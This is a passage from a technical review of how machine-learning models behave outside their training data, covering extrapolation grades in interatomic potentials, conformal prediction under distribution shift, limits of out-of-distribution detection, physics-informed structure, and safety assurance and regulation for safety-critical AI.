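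Interatomic models have richer features, and the GRACE models now include a score of this kind, called an extrapolation grade. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* computes it for each atom as follows:

1. Take the thousands of numbers with which the model describes the atom's surroundings, and scale them so that the whole list has length 1.
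2. Compress the list to 128 numbers with a fixed random projection, and append the logarithms of the original lengths. Call the result z.
3. Find the nearest cluster of training atoms of the same element. Let μ be its centre and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how widely it spreads in each direction.
4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance, σ = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].
5. Divide σ by the cluster's threshold θ to get the grade, γ = σ/θ.

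The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a step in directions where the training atoms vary little. If a cluster has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a step of 2 is a distance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. Dividing these distances by a threshold of 2.5 gives grades of 0.4 and 1.6.

The threshold is the median distance of the cluster's own training atoms plus three standard deviations, with the standard deviation estimated by a method that extreme values barely affect. A grade above 1 therefore means that the atom is unusual compared with the training atoms, not that its force error exceeds some limit. Between 2% and 5% of the training atoms have grades above 1. If each atom in a familiar 100-atom structure independently had a 2% chance of a grade above 1, 87% of such structures would contain at least one such atom. An alarm for the whole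 structure therefore needs a stricter rule than a single atom with a grade above 1.

Without the scaling in the first step, the method made the serious error of classifying severely stretched crystals as familiar. When a crystal stretches so far that an atom's neighbours leave the model's range, the raw numbers shrink towards zero, which is well within the broad spread of training values. The unscaled version was slightly better at ranking force errors, so a developer choosing by correlation alone would have picked the wrong version.

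The grade flagged 28.9% of atoms in the unfamiliar SMAX structures. The average force error was 0.123 electronvolts per ångström for unflagged atoms and 8.4 for flagged ones. This is strong evidence that the grade finds bad predictions, although a few extreme errors inflate the average for flagged atoms. At high grades, the median error stopped rising while the worst errors kept getting larger, so a high grade means that the error could be enormous but doesn't establish that it is.

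The grade adds from less than 1% to about 6% to the computing time. An ensemble of three models takes about three times as much computing time but ranks errors better. In a controlled comparison on SMAX, the ensemble's rank correlation with individual atoms' errors was 0.85, compared with 0.54 for the grade.

The grade was less useful on materials close to the training data. In a test of predicted formation energies, discarding the 20% of materials with a grade above 1 reduced the average error only from 17.7 to 16.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The discarded predictions therefore had an average error of about 23, and many of them were probably good enough to use. In a test of thermal conductivity, the same cutoff excluded two materials, both of which the model had predicted accurately.

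### Ranges with a guarantee

Engineers often want a range around a prediction rather than a warning. Conformal prediction can add one to any model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the simplest version. Take n cases that the model hasn't trained on and record the size of its error on each. For a new input, the range is the prediction plus or minus q, where q is the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee is

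P(the range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

Conformal prediction requires the n held-out cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. If n is 99, the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, though a bad one gets wide ranges. But the 90% is an average over all cases, and the ranges can miss the true value much more often for some kinds of input.

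A shift in the data breaks exchangeability. Barber and colleagues bound the resulting loss of coverage using the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the cases are independent, with the old ones from one distribution and the new one from another, this loss is at most 2d. Where the two distributions don't overlap, d is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that estimating d is impractical without knowing both distributions' densities.

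Prediction ranges can become much less reliable outside the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, using ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time (95% coverage). On familiar data, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. The hardest tests used conditions such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data, or an engine fault absent from it. In these tests, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a range. Tuning the methods on familiar data didn't help, because how much they improved there was almost unrelated to how much they improved under the hardest shifts.

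A model's prediction ranges don't necessarily widen when its errors grow outside the training data. In *SteelAgent* (2026), ranges for the strength of steel were meant to contain 90% of the true values. They contained 91.0% in a random test but only 37.6% when the test data came from a source absent from training. Their average width varied only between 357 and 412 megapascals across the tests. Medical models can fail in the same way. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models on a different group of patients, and all five had coverage below 30% against a target of 90%.

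The twelfth method in the engineering comparison, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. It assumes that the relationship between inputs and answers hasn't changed and that the old and new inputs overlap. In the hardest tests, it gave no finite range for 85% of cases on average. This is reasonable when the old cases contain no relevant evidence, but it leaves the engineer without a prediction range. Of the few concrete-strength values for which it did give a finite range, only 67% fell inside. Gaussian processes could produce ranges that contained every value, but those ranges were twice as wide as the entire spread of the values being predicted.

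Lawal and colleagues also found that disagreement within an ensemble ranked its errors correctly but underestimated their size. An engineer could therefore use disagreement to choose which predictions to check first, but not to set a safety margin.

### Unfamiliar but not wrong

Distance-based signals all detect unfamiliar inputs, but users usually want to detect wrong answers. *Exactness at Inference* illustrates the difference with the function sin(x² + y²). The training points lie between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and the test points between 2.2 and 4, so u = x² + y² ranges from 1 to 4.84 in the training data and from 4.84 to 16 in the test data.

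A sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. The test values between 7.28 and 11.12, and those above 13.57, are therefore a whole number of periods away from values in the training data. They make up 56.3% of the test points. Anyone who knows that the function depends on u and repeats with this period can look up the outputs at these points in the training data. A search over formulas found the exact rule, which predicted these outputs with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶.

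On average, these points were farther from the training data than the other test points (1.16 units compared with 0.82), and the predictions of an ensemble of six networks differed more on them. Both measures therefore tended to rank the answerable points as more uncertain. A system that declined to answer at distant points would have rejected many whose answers the training data already determined.

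This was a false alarm only for a model that had the rule. The ensemble's average error was 4.43 on the answerable points and 4.21 on the rest, so a warning on both groups would have been right for the ensemble. The exact formula also gives correct answers on the other 43.7%, which the study counts as undetermined. As with the straight line discussed earlier, a measure that uses only the data can't show which models will fail.

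Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, but it also accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. This was no better than flagging 5% of examples at random. However, SNLI contains different sentences for the same task, so the model may have judged many of them correctly. Training a model to be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier this way, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

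The reverse problem occurs when an input looks familiar but its correct answer has changed. If an ageing sensor starts to read too low, its readings can stay within their usual range while the true values move. No detector that uses only the inputs can identify this change. Comparing predictions with later measurements can reveal it, but only after some errors have happened.

### What a detector can learn

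Better detectors will not remove all of these problems, because a detector trained only on familiar inputs has no examples of what it must find. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that no algorithm can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input. This is to be expected when the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar, but they also proved impossibility results for cases where the two kinds never overlap. They concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

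Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the second result by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee reliable detection, even if we can choose any detector and collect as much data as we like. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and the unfamiliar inputs could all be in those gaps.

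Detection becomes possible if we also assume that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data cover more of the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is also learnable without this gap if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

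These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't contradict the good results in chemistry, but they explain why a detector's success on one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. For example, Li and colleagues found that the features that best separated one unfamiliar set of images from the training data made detection worse on other sets.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

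Whether a detector is worth using depends on how serious its false alarms and missed inputs are. Suppose a model receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and gets half of the unfamiliar ones wrong. A detector with roughly the performance that Li and colleagues measured would flag 40 of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, so 495 of its 535 warnings would be false alarms. If the 60 missed inputs are as likely to cause errors as the flagged ones, 30 errors would go unnoticed.

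Let each check by a person cost 1 and always find the right answer, and ignore errors on familiar inputs. The total costs are then:

| Cost of an unnoticed error | No checks | Check flagged inputs | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 835 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 3,535 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 30,535 | 10,000 |

The detector is the cheapest option only if an unnoticed error costs between about 27 and 316 times as much as a check. Below that range, the false alarms cost more than the errors the detector prevents. Above it, the errors it misses cost so much that people should check every input, or not use the model if they can't. A stricter threshold would catch more unfamiliar inputs but produce more false alarms. In a moving vehicle, a false alarm can itself be dangerous if it leads to sudden braking.

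The problem is harder when unfamiliar inputs are rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, the detector would still produce about 500 false alarms but would prevent only two errors. The warnings would then be worthwhile only if an unnoticed error were at least about 250 times as bad as having to check an input.

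## Built-in structure and broader data as remedies

A detector can at best stop people from relying on a bad prediction. To get a good one, developers have two main options. They can broaden the training data until it covers the new cases, or they can build known structure into the model so that its rule still holds outside that data.

### How much data it takes

The great advantage of broader data is that nobody needs to know the underlying law or predict what will go wrong. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros calls data the "unsung hero" of the AI revolution. Several experiments described earlier support this view. For example, video models made far fewer physical mistakes when their training covered more combinations of objects.

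Inside the training region, errors fall predictably as the data get denser. If a ReLU network joins neighbouring training points with straight lines, its error between two points is at most

Mh²/8

where h is the distance between the points and M is the largest size of the true function's second derivative there. Halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter, so with one input, a hundredfold reduction takes ten times as many straight pieces. With more inputs, the pieces have to shrink in every direction. *Exactness at Inference* calculates that an error of ε with d inputs takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces. With six inputs, the same hundredfold reduction takes a million times as many. Real data are often less demanding, because they tend to vary in fewer directions than they have inputs.

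The network also has to be large enough to use the data. In the paper's experiment with x², increasing the training set from 5 to 150 points cut the error of a network with 12 hidden units from 0.399 to 0.052, but the network could have at most 12 bends, however much data it was trained on.

Coverage is harder still when many independent factors can vary. For a robot, these could be the object, its position, the surface, the lighting, the camera angle and the wording of the instruction. If each of these six factors had ten possible values, there would be a million combinations, and a dataset with 100,000 different combinations would leave out 90% of them.

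How much this matters depends on how the factors interact. If each factor simply adds its own effect, a model has to learn one baseline and nine differences per factor, or 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 numbers, and 55 well-chosen combinations are enough to determine them. If any two factors can interact, each of the 15 pairs adds another 9 × 9 numbers, and so on for larger groups:

| Largest group of factors that interact | Combinations needed, at least |
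|---|---|
| 1 (effects simply add up) | 55 |
| 2 | 1,270 |
| 3 | 15,850 |
| 4 | 114,265 |
| 5 | 468,559 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 |

These minimums assume exact measurements and a model that allows only interactions of the stated size. An ordinary network does not have this restriction, which may be why the image-recognition networks described earlier needed most of the combinations before they did well on the rest. A correct assumption about how the factors interact can therefore replace a lot of data.

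Some data don't exist yet, such as measurements of a much warmer climate. Developers can simulate them, as they do for climate emulators, so that the network only has to interpolate between simulations. The extrapolation then depends on the simulator's equations, and if these are wrong about a warmer climate, the network will reproduce the mistake.

### Four ways to build in structure

Conventional scientific models consist mostly of built-in structure. Karpatne and colleagues explain that scientists expect these models to work in new places and future conditions because they assume the equations hold everywhere. Even so, the models need data. One model of lake water quality has several hundred parameters that scientists must calibrate for each lake, and its nutrient equations are rough because nobody fully understands the processes.

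Other methods build in only part of the answer and learn the rest:

| Method | Fixed in advance | Fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric network | How the output responds to changes such as rotation | Everything else about the function |
| Physics-constrained loss | An equation, with a penalty for violating it | The whole function |
| Hybrid model | A numerical solver and its equations | Whatever the solver leaves out |
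| Symbolic regression | A list of permitted operations | The formula and its constants |

**Symmetric networks.** Suppose a quantity depends only on the distance r from a centre. A developer can give the network only r as input. Rotating the input doesn't change r, so the prediction is the same at every angle, even if the training data cover only a few angles. In the example with six factors, a symmetry that makes one factor irrelevant reduces the million combinations to 100,000.

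**Physics-constrained losses.** The sine curve from the earlier experiment satisfies y″ = −y. A developer who knows this can train a network f to minimise

average of [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]² + λ × average of [f″(zⱼ) + f(zⱼ)]²

The first term compares the network with the measurements. The second penalises the network for violating the equation at points zⱼ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. The points zⱼ need no measurements, so the developer can place them beyond π, where the penalty pushes the network towards the right continuation. If they all lie between −π and π, the penalty has no direct effect outside that range.

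*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval et al., 2024) introduced NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid model of the atmosphere. It uses a numerical solver for large-scale air movements and a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. NeuralGCM was competitive with the best weather models and could simulate several decades of climate when given the sea temperatures, but it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The neural network is the more likely cause of this failure, because the solver's equations of motion also hold in a warmer world.

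**Symbolic regression** searches over formulas and can find the exact law, which then works at any distance from the data. The search can also fail, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and noise makes it harder. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) gave SINDy, a symbolic regression method, all the terms it needed to describe charged particles in a simulation. Its worst error in a coefficient was 0.07% with exact data, but 94% with 5% noise. This version estimated rates of change by subtracting neighbouring measurements, which amplifies noise. A version that used integrals instead had a worst error of 10%.

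### Fitted parts pass on their limits

*Exactness at Inference* proposes that in all such mixtures, an output inherits the limits of every fitted part on the path from the input to it. Fitted parts elsewhere in the model don't affect that output. An engineer can therefore look for possible failures by inspecting the design before running any tests.

An experiment with the function 1/r² illustrates the rule. The researchers trained symmetric networks that received only r. Their average error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at new angles, which tested only the exact part of the calculation. At new distances, which tested the fitted part, the error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks. Similarly, the GRACE interatomic models have built-in rotational symmetry, but their force errors were still very large for atoms in unfamiliar surroundings.

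The rule identifies where a model could fail, but a fitted part on the path can still work well if its inputs are familiar. The program described earlier relied on this when it cut long texts into short pieces.

### A reversed charge

Wang and colleagues tested how far a supplied rule can take a learned model. They simulated charged particles on a ring and on a two-dimensional grid, as well as waves in shallow water. Their structured models had about 9,000 parameters and roughly this form:

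change in state = energy-conserving motion − damping + known external force

The researchers supplied this form and the rule that charge multiplies the interaction between a particle and the surrounding field. The models learned the energy function, the interaction and the damping rate.

The particle simulations had two controls of similar size. One was a plain network. In the other, particles also interacted through fields, but the network had to learn the effect of charge instead of multiplying by it.

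| Test | Plain network | Fields, learned effect of charge | Fields, charge as a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mixture of familiar charges, grid | 47% | 90% | 98% |
| Reversed charge, ring | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reversed charge, grid | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The first row gives the share of simulations in which the model predicted the right direction of orbit. The other rows show how many of ten trained models got the direction right in most simulations.

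Both field-based models could handle a new mixture of charges because each particle still followed a familiar local rule. Only the model that used charge as a multiplier reliably handled a reversed charge, because multiplying by −1 automatically reversed the force. All the particles in the relevant training data had circled in the same direction, and on the ring the controls mostly kept predicting that direction. The multiplication rule was built into the successful model, and the parts it learned were accurate enough for the rule to work.

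Those learned parts still limited its accuracy. On the grid, the error in a particle's speed grew from 4.6% after 25 steps to 36% after 200, as the particle moved into states that the training data didn't cover. The model also failed when something changed and it lacked the right rule for the change. When the researchers altered the width of the particles on the ring, its error was 111 times normal, compared with only 1.4 times normal for a control with the new width built in.

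Training on two sizes of charge instead of one did not change the structured model's errors on larger charges. This is weak evidence against broader data, because the model already had the correct rule for charge.

Energy was harder to get right. In the first round of tests on the ring, every learned model failed to keep its energy within 5% of the starting value for 50,000 steps, a hundred times the length of a training simulation. The structured model conserved the energy function it had learned, but that function flattened out beyond the training data. The simulated particles and fields could therefore drift far away, gaining real energy while the learned energy stayed constant. Networks of this general type conserve only their own estimate of the energy, though *Exactness at Inference* cites them as an example of exact energy conservation.

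The researchers then required the learned energy to keep rising far from the data. With this change, all five structured models on the ring stayed bounded, although their worst simulations still deviated by 5% to 12%. On the grid, the worst deviation was 0.4%. Four of the five models that had to learn the effect of charge still broke down on the ring. They had learned the force on a particle separately from the particle's effect on the field, and the mismatch between the two kept adding energy.

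### When the structure is wrong

These models had the right structure because the researchers had written the simulators themselves. To test the effect of a wrong assumption, Wang and colleagues used a spring with energy ½x² + ¼βx⁴, where β controls how much the spring stiffens as it stretches. The model assumed an energy of the form ½kx² plus a limited correction. It fitted the data 42 times better than a generic network of the same size when β = 0, but 213 times worse when β = 4.

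An engineer could use this comparison as a warning, since it requires no data from outside the training region. But the generic network did better only once β reached about 0.25, so the comparison missed smaller mistakes. It also failed for bouncing objects and dry friction, where a wrong assumption can show up mainly in brief events.

A wrong rule can fit the training data perfectly. If every training charge is positive, a law with force proportional to the charge q and one with force proportional to its absolute value |q| make identical predictions, but they predict opposite forces for a negative charge.

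Built-in constraints can also do harm when they are false for the system being modeled. The structured models could remove energy through damping but never add it that way. When Wang and colleagues simulated a system with negative damping, whose energy grew about 22,000-fold, the constrained model set its damping to zero and missed the growth. A version without the constraint tracked the energy to within about 1%. The constraint did help when the data left the sign of the damping unclear. On a system that neither gained nor lost energy, three of five unconstrained models learned a small source of energy that did not exist.

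Symbolic regression has the same weakness if its list of operations is incomplete. In *Exactness at Inference*, the search that found the exact rule sin(x² + y²) had sine on its list. Without sine, the best formula had a squared error of 0.022. Someone with exact data could tell that this formula was wrong, but noise could hide a smaller error.

Structure doesn't always have to be exactly right to be useful, though. *Exactness at Inference* holds that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its calculation has the same structure as the process behind the data. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* provides evidence that this is too strict. The study trained models on one side of a phase transition, such as the temperature T꜀ above which a magnet loses its magnetism, and tested them on the other side. Near T꜀, the magnet's free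 energy is approximately

a(T − T꜀)m² + bm⁴

where m is the magnetisation and a and b are positive. Above T꜀, the energy is lowest at m = 0. Below it, the first term is negative, and the energy has two lowest points at nonzero values of m. The formula itself doesn't change, so a polynomial fitted above T꜀ can predict magnetism that never occurred in its training data.

Only one of the five test cases was exactly a polynomial, but on four of them polynomial regression had an average error of 2% to 12% of the normal variation in the true values, compared with 23% to 40% for a plain network. Physics-constrained and hybrid networks also failed to capture the change of phase, which the researchers attribute to how their neural parts extrapolate. In the fifth case, a fluid heated from below, the plain network had a slightly smaller error than the polynomial because the true temperature profile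 stopped changing, much as the network's output did. But the network's estimate of where the transition occurs was about twice as far off as the polynomial's.

With a restricted class of functions, one can also limit the error in advance:

squared error outside ≤ Γ × squared error inside

Here Γ is the largest ratio, across all functions in the class, of a function's average square outside the training region to its average square inside it. If the class contains only multiples of x, with training inputs from 0 to 1 and test inputs from 1 to 2, Γ is 7. For multiples of x², it is 31. If every function is allowed, Γ is infinite. The limit is valid only if the difference between the true function and the model belongs to the chosen class, and data from inside the region can't establish that.

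### Sutton, Welling and who supplies the structure

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that depend on researchers' knowledge. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Consistent with this advice, AlphaFold 3's developers dropped the rotational symmetry built into AlphaFold 2 and trained the new model on randomly rotated structures. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 support Sutton's argument more strongly, since at least one came from a general-purpose model without special training in mathematics.

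Welling replied that problems start when models extrapolate. Kutz and colleagues, including Welling, add that successes such as speech recognition and computer vision depend on interpolation. They still consider better data a good remedy where people can collect it. A chess or Go program can play as many games as it needs under known rules, but nobody can collect observations of a future climate.

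*Exactness at Inference* objects that known remedies work only because people build in the right structure. Giving a network rotational symmetry doesn't give it the inverse-square law, which someone must also supply. On this view, making a model larger improves only the part fitted to data. The paper acknowledges that ordinary networks also depend on human choices, such as architecture and training method, but points out that an explicit assumption is easier to inspect and dispute.

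The objection is right about the models Wang and colleagues built, but it is less convincing for models with very broad training. The video models that predicted swinging lamps followed the pendulum law beyond the lengths in their lamp data, although nobody had built that law in. A language model, which is itself a general method, can also supply explicit structure by writing an equation or a simulator for a new problem. Someone would still have to check what it writes, as the unrealistic simulations of a short circuit showed.

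Existing experiments don't show how much scale alone can improve performance outside the training data. Wang and colleagues trained plain networks with 10,000 to 100 million parameters and found none that reliably handled a reversed charge. But only one size was consistently competent at the original task, so they call the result inconclusive. Larger models were not consistently better on the physics benchmark described earlier, either.

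A fairer test would exclude all data from a region chosen in advance, then train larger general models on more varied data from elsewhere. The result would favour Sutton if their errors in that region kept falling towards those of the best structured models, and Welling if the errors levelled off while structured models trained on the same data did much better. Adding data from the region itself would not help decide between them, because both expect that to reduce errors.

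## What safety-critical use requires

Broader data and built-in structure make errors rarer, and detectors catch some of the rest, but a few still go undetected. Safety engineers have long had the same problem with brakes, valves and ordinary software, and they handle it by deciding how much risk is acceptable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates, which varies by use.

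The National Academies compare an image classifier that is wrong 3.0% of the time with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because most misclassified images wouldn't cause an accident. But the gap is so large that engineers can't expect to close it by improving the model alone, so they need a system that is more reliable than the model inside it.

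Adding more models is not enough, because classifiers trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, like the ensembles described earlier. If six classifiers were each wrong 3% of the time and their errors were independent, all six would be wrong about the same image less than once in a billion times. Shared mistakes make this more likely. Adding different kinds of sensor, such as radar and lidar, helps more because they can still work when a camera image is unclear.

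### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that would have given such a record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a million trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million. Showing with the same confidence that it is at most one in a billion takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of operation, that is about 342,000 years for one machine, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 running day and night. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough for assurance.

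The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose that 0.1% of actual use falls outside the tested conditions, and that the system fails 5% of the time there. Out of a million uses, 1,000 are outside the tested conditions and 50 of those fail. The table compares two ways of reducing the total:

| Situation | Failures inside, at most | Failures outside | Total per million uses |
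|---|---|---|---|
| One million clean trials | 3 | 50 | 53 |
| Ten million clean trials | 0.3 | 50 | 50.3 |
| One million clean trials, with only 0.01% of use outside | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Ten times as much testing of the same kind hardly changes the total, but keeping the system out of most unfamiliar situations cuts it by 85%.

If the million trials had been a random sample of actual use, about 50 would have failed, and a record with no failures would have been practically impossible. Random sampling therefore solves the problem as long as the mix of conditions stays the same, but the mix often changes. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at one with very different patients. Cases that were rare at the first hospital can be common at the second, and learning methods tend to make more mistakes on rare cases.

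### Building a safety argument

More trials can't reduce the 50 failures outside the tested conditions, so engineers try to make such conditions rarer and less harmful. They usually combine five steps:

1. Define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system may run.
2. Show that the training and test data cover this domain.
3. Add a monitor that checks during use whether the system is still inside it.
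4. Provide a fallback, such as a simpler controller or a safe stop.
5. Combine the evidence in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

A driving system might be limited to freeways, in daytime and good weather. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks for a separate and more detailed operating domain for the learned component, with parameters such as the brightness, contrast and blur of a camera image. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another, because a fixed minimum and maximum for each would also allow combinations for which there is no data.

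However, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, describe writing a complete list of conditions as extremely challenging for complex systems and say that the result is often incomplete. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, adds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for its learned part. Even a complete list doesn't make everything inside the domain familiar, because a new kind of vehicle can still appear on a freeway on a sunny day.

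Open-ended inputs make this first step much harder. A developer can specify a permitted range for brightness, but not for the sentences people might type into a language model or say to a robot. One solution is to limit users to a fixed list of instructions. The developer can then test each instruction, but the product loses some of the flexibility that makes a general model attractive.

The second step is difficult for any learned component. As the National Academies explain, training examples take the place of a written specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. EASA asks developers to establish where their data came from, whether the data are complete and representative, and how independent the test data are from the training data.

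A company that adapts another company's foundation model often can't answer these questions, because the provider keeps the pretraining data secret. It can't rule out that its test cases were in those data, which would make the test too easy. It also can't measure how far a new input is from the pretraining data. It can still collect fresh cases from its own operational design domain and measure the errors there. In the table above, those measurements would establish the limit of 3 failures inside the tested conditions, but they would provide no evidence about the 50 outside.

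The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) lists proprietary weights and restricted data among the things that often prevent rigorous checks in science. It recommends requalifying a system after any change to the data, the model, the controller or the operating conditions. A customer can't do this if a provider updates a hosted model without notice.

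### Monitors and fallbacks in practice

A monitor for the operational design domain is easy to build for conditions that a machine can measure directly, such as location or time of day. It is less reliable when it has to recognise fog or a strange object, because it depends on a learned model that can also make errors. The detector in the earlier cost example flagged 40% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. At those rates, it would flag 400 of the 1,000 unfamiliar uses here. If the other 600 still fail 5% of the time, 30 failures remain.

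The same monitor would also raise about 50,000 false alarms per million uses, so the fallback would have to be very reliable. A fallback that fails once in 10,000 activations would add about 5 failures, and the total would fall from 53 to 38. One that fails once in 1,000 would add about 50, making the system less safe than it would be without the monitor.

Because detectors miss some unfamiliar situations, Dietterich (2025) recommends also watching for near misses, such as hard braking, extreme steering or getting too close to another object. These signals can reveal a new kind of failure before it causes harm. Developers then need a process for collecting data on the new situation, retraining the model and validating it again.

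The safe fallback depends on the machine. A car can often stop, but even this can be the wrong response, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over while dragging a pedestrian. An aircraft in flight can't stop. For industrial and scientific systems, the National Academies suggest switching to a certified conventional controller or temporarily holding the last good output. Holding an output works only if the process changes slowly enough for that output to remain acceptable until someone takes over.

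In the example, an assurance case needs evidence for the limit of 3 in a million, the 0.1% of use outside the tested conditions and the 5% failure rate there. A developer could estimate the 0.1% by running the system in shadow mode, where it records what it would do but controls nothing. The developer could estimate the 5% by testing the system in unusual conditions. These methods would miss situations that nobody recognised or thought to test, so the developer has to keep checking both estimates after the system enters service.

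For high-risk uses such as power grids and fusion experiments, the National Academies recommend setting the acceptance criteria in advance. A model should first control a simulation, then real hardware in a laboratory, and then run in shadow mode at the site. If the evidence is sufficient only for some conditions, operators should limit the model to those conditions or use it only for advice.

The report on science calls foundation models' ability to extrapolate to new physical conditions "largely aspirational". The report on safety-critical systems says that their performance falls short of safety standards, but it describes the situation at the end of 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. It also objects that the models and their training data are so large that tracing an error to its cause is nearly impossible. That objection still holds, because a higher average score doesn't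 make errors easier to trace.

### What regulators ask for

Aviation has the most detailed guidance on unfamiliar inputs. EASA's March 2024 paper covers systems that assist pilots and other staff or work alongside them. EASA asks developers to include requirements for monitoring the operational design domain, detecting out-of-distribution inputs and recording data in operation. The paper is not law, and EASA acknowledges that current technology may be unable to meet some of the objectives.

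Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications that would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. In June 2026, it proposed a new issue of the guidance that would cover advanced automation, including operations with no human present, and accepted comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). mefby's essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the June proposal cautiously allows ready-made models, such as language models, but strictly limits how critical their tasks can be.

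EASA (2026) also told a conference of aviation authorities in September that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool should meet requirements that match the risk. A language model that finds proofs for a proof checker to verify may therefore not need qualification, but one that predicts metal fatigue should meet those requirements unless engineers confirm each prediction.

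The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers black-box systems unsuitable for such applications if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions.

Two standards for road vehicles cover different kinds of failure. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that work as designed but encounter a situation they can't handle. Waymo's two collisions with the same towed pickup seem to be the second kind, because the software mispredicted an unusual movement. A third standard, UL 4600, sets out how to build a safety case for an autonomous product.

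A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires manufacturers to have audited systems for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life, and to show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible (UN News, 2026). A parallel set of rules requires a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

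These rules don't set a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach, according to the account of the January draft in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That makes sense if the main danger comes from conditions missing from any fixed test, but it makes much depend on how critically the authorities examine each manufacturer's argument. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the regulations as the start of a framework rather than as final proof of the technology.

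In the United States, the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets manufacturers describe planned changes to an AI-enabled medical device in advance. Once the agency has accepted the plan, they can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A manufacturer could use this to retrain a model on newly discovered cases after approval, but a change outside the plan can still require a new application.

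The FDA's broader guidance on designing, deploying and maintaining AI-enabled devices is still a draft. Its recommendations are nonbinding, and the FDA has put the final version on its lower-priority list.

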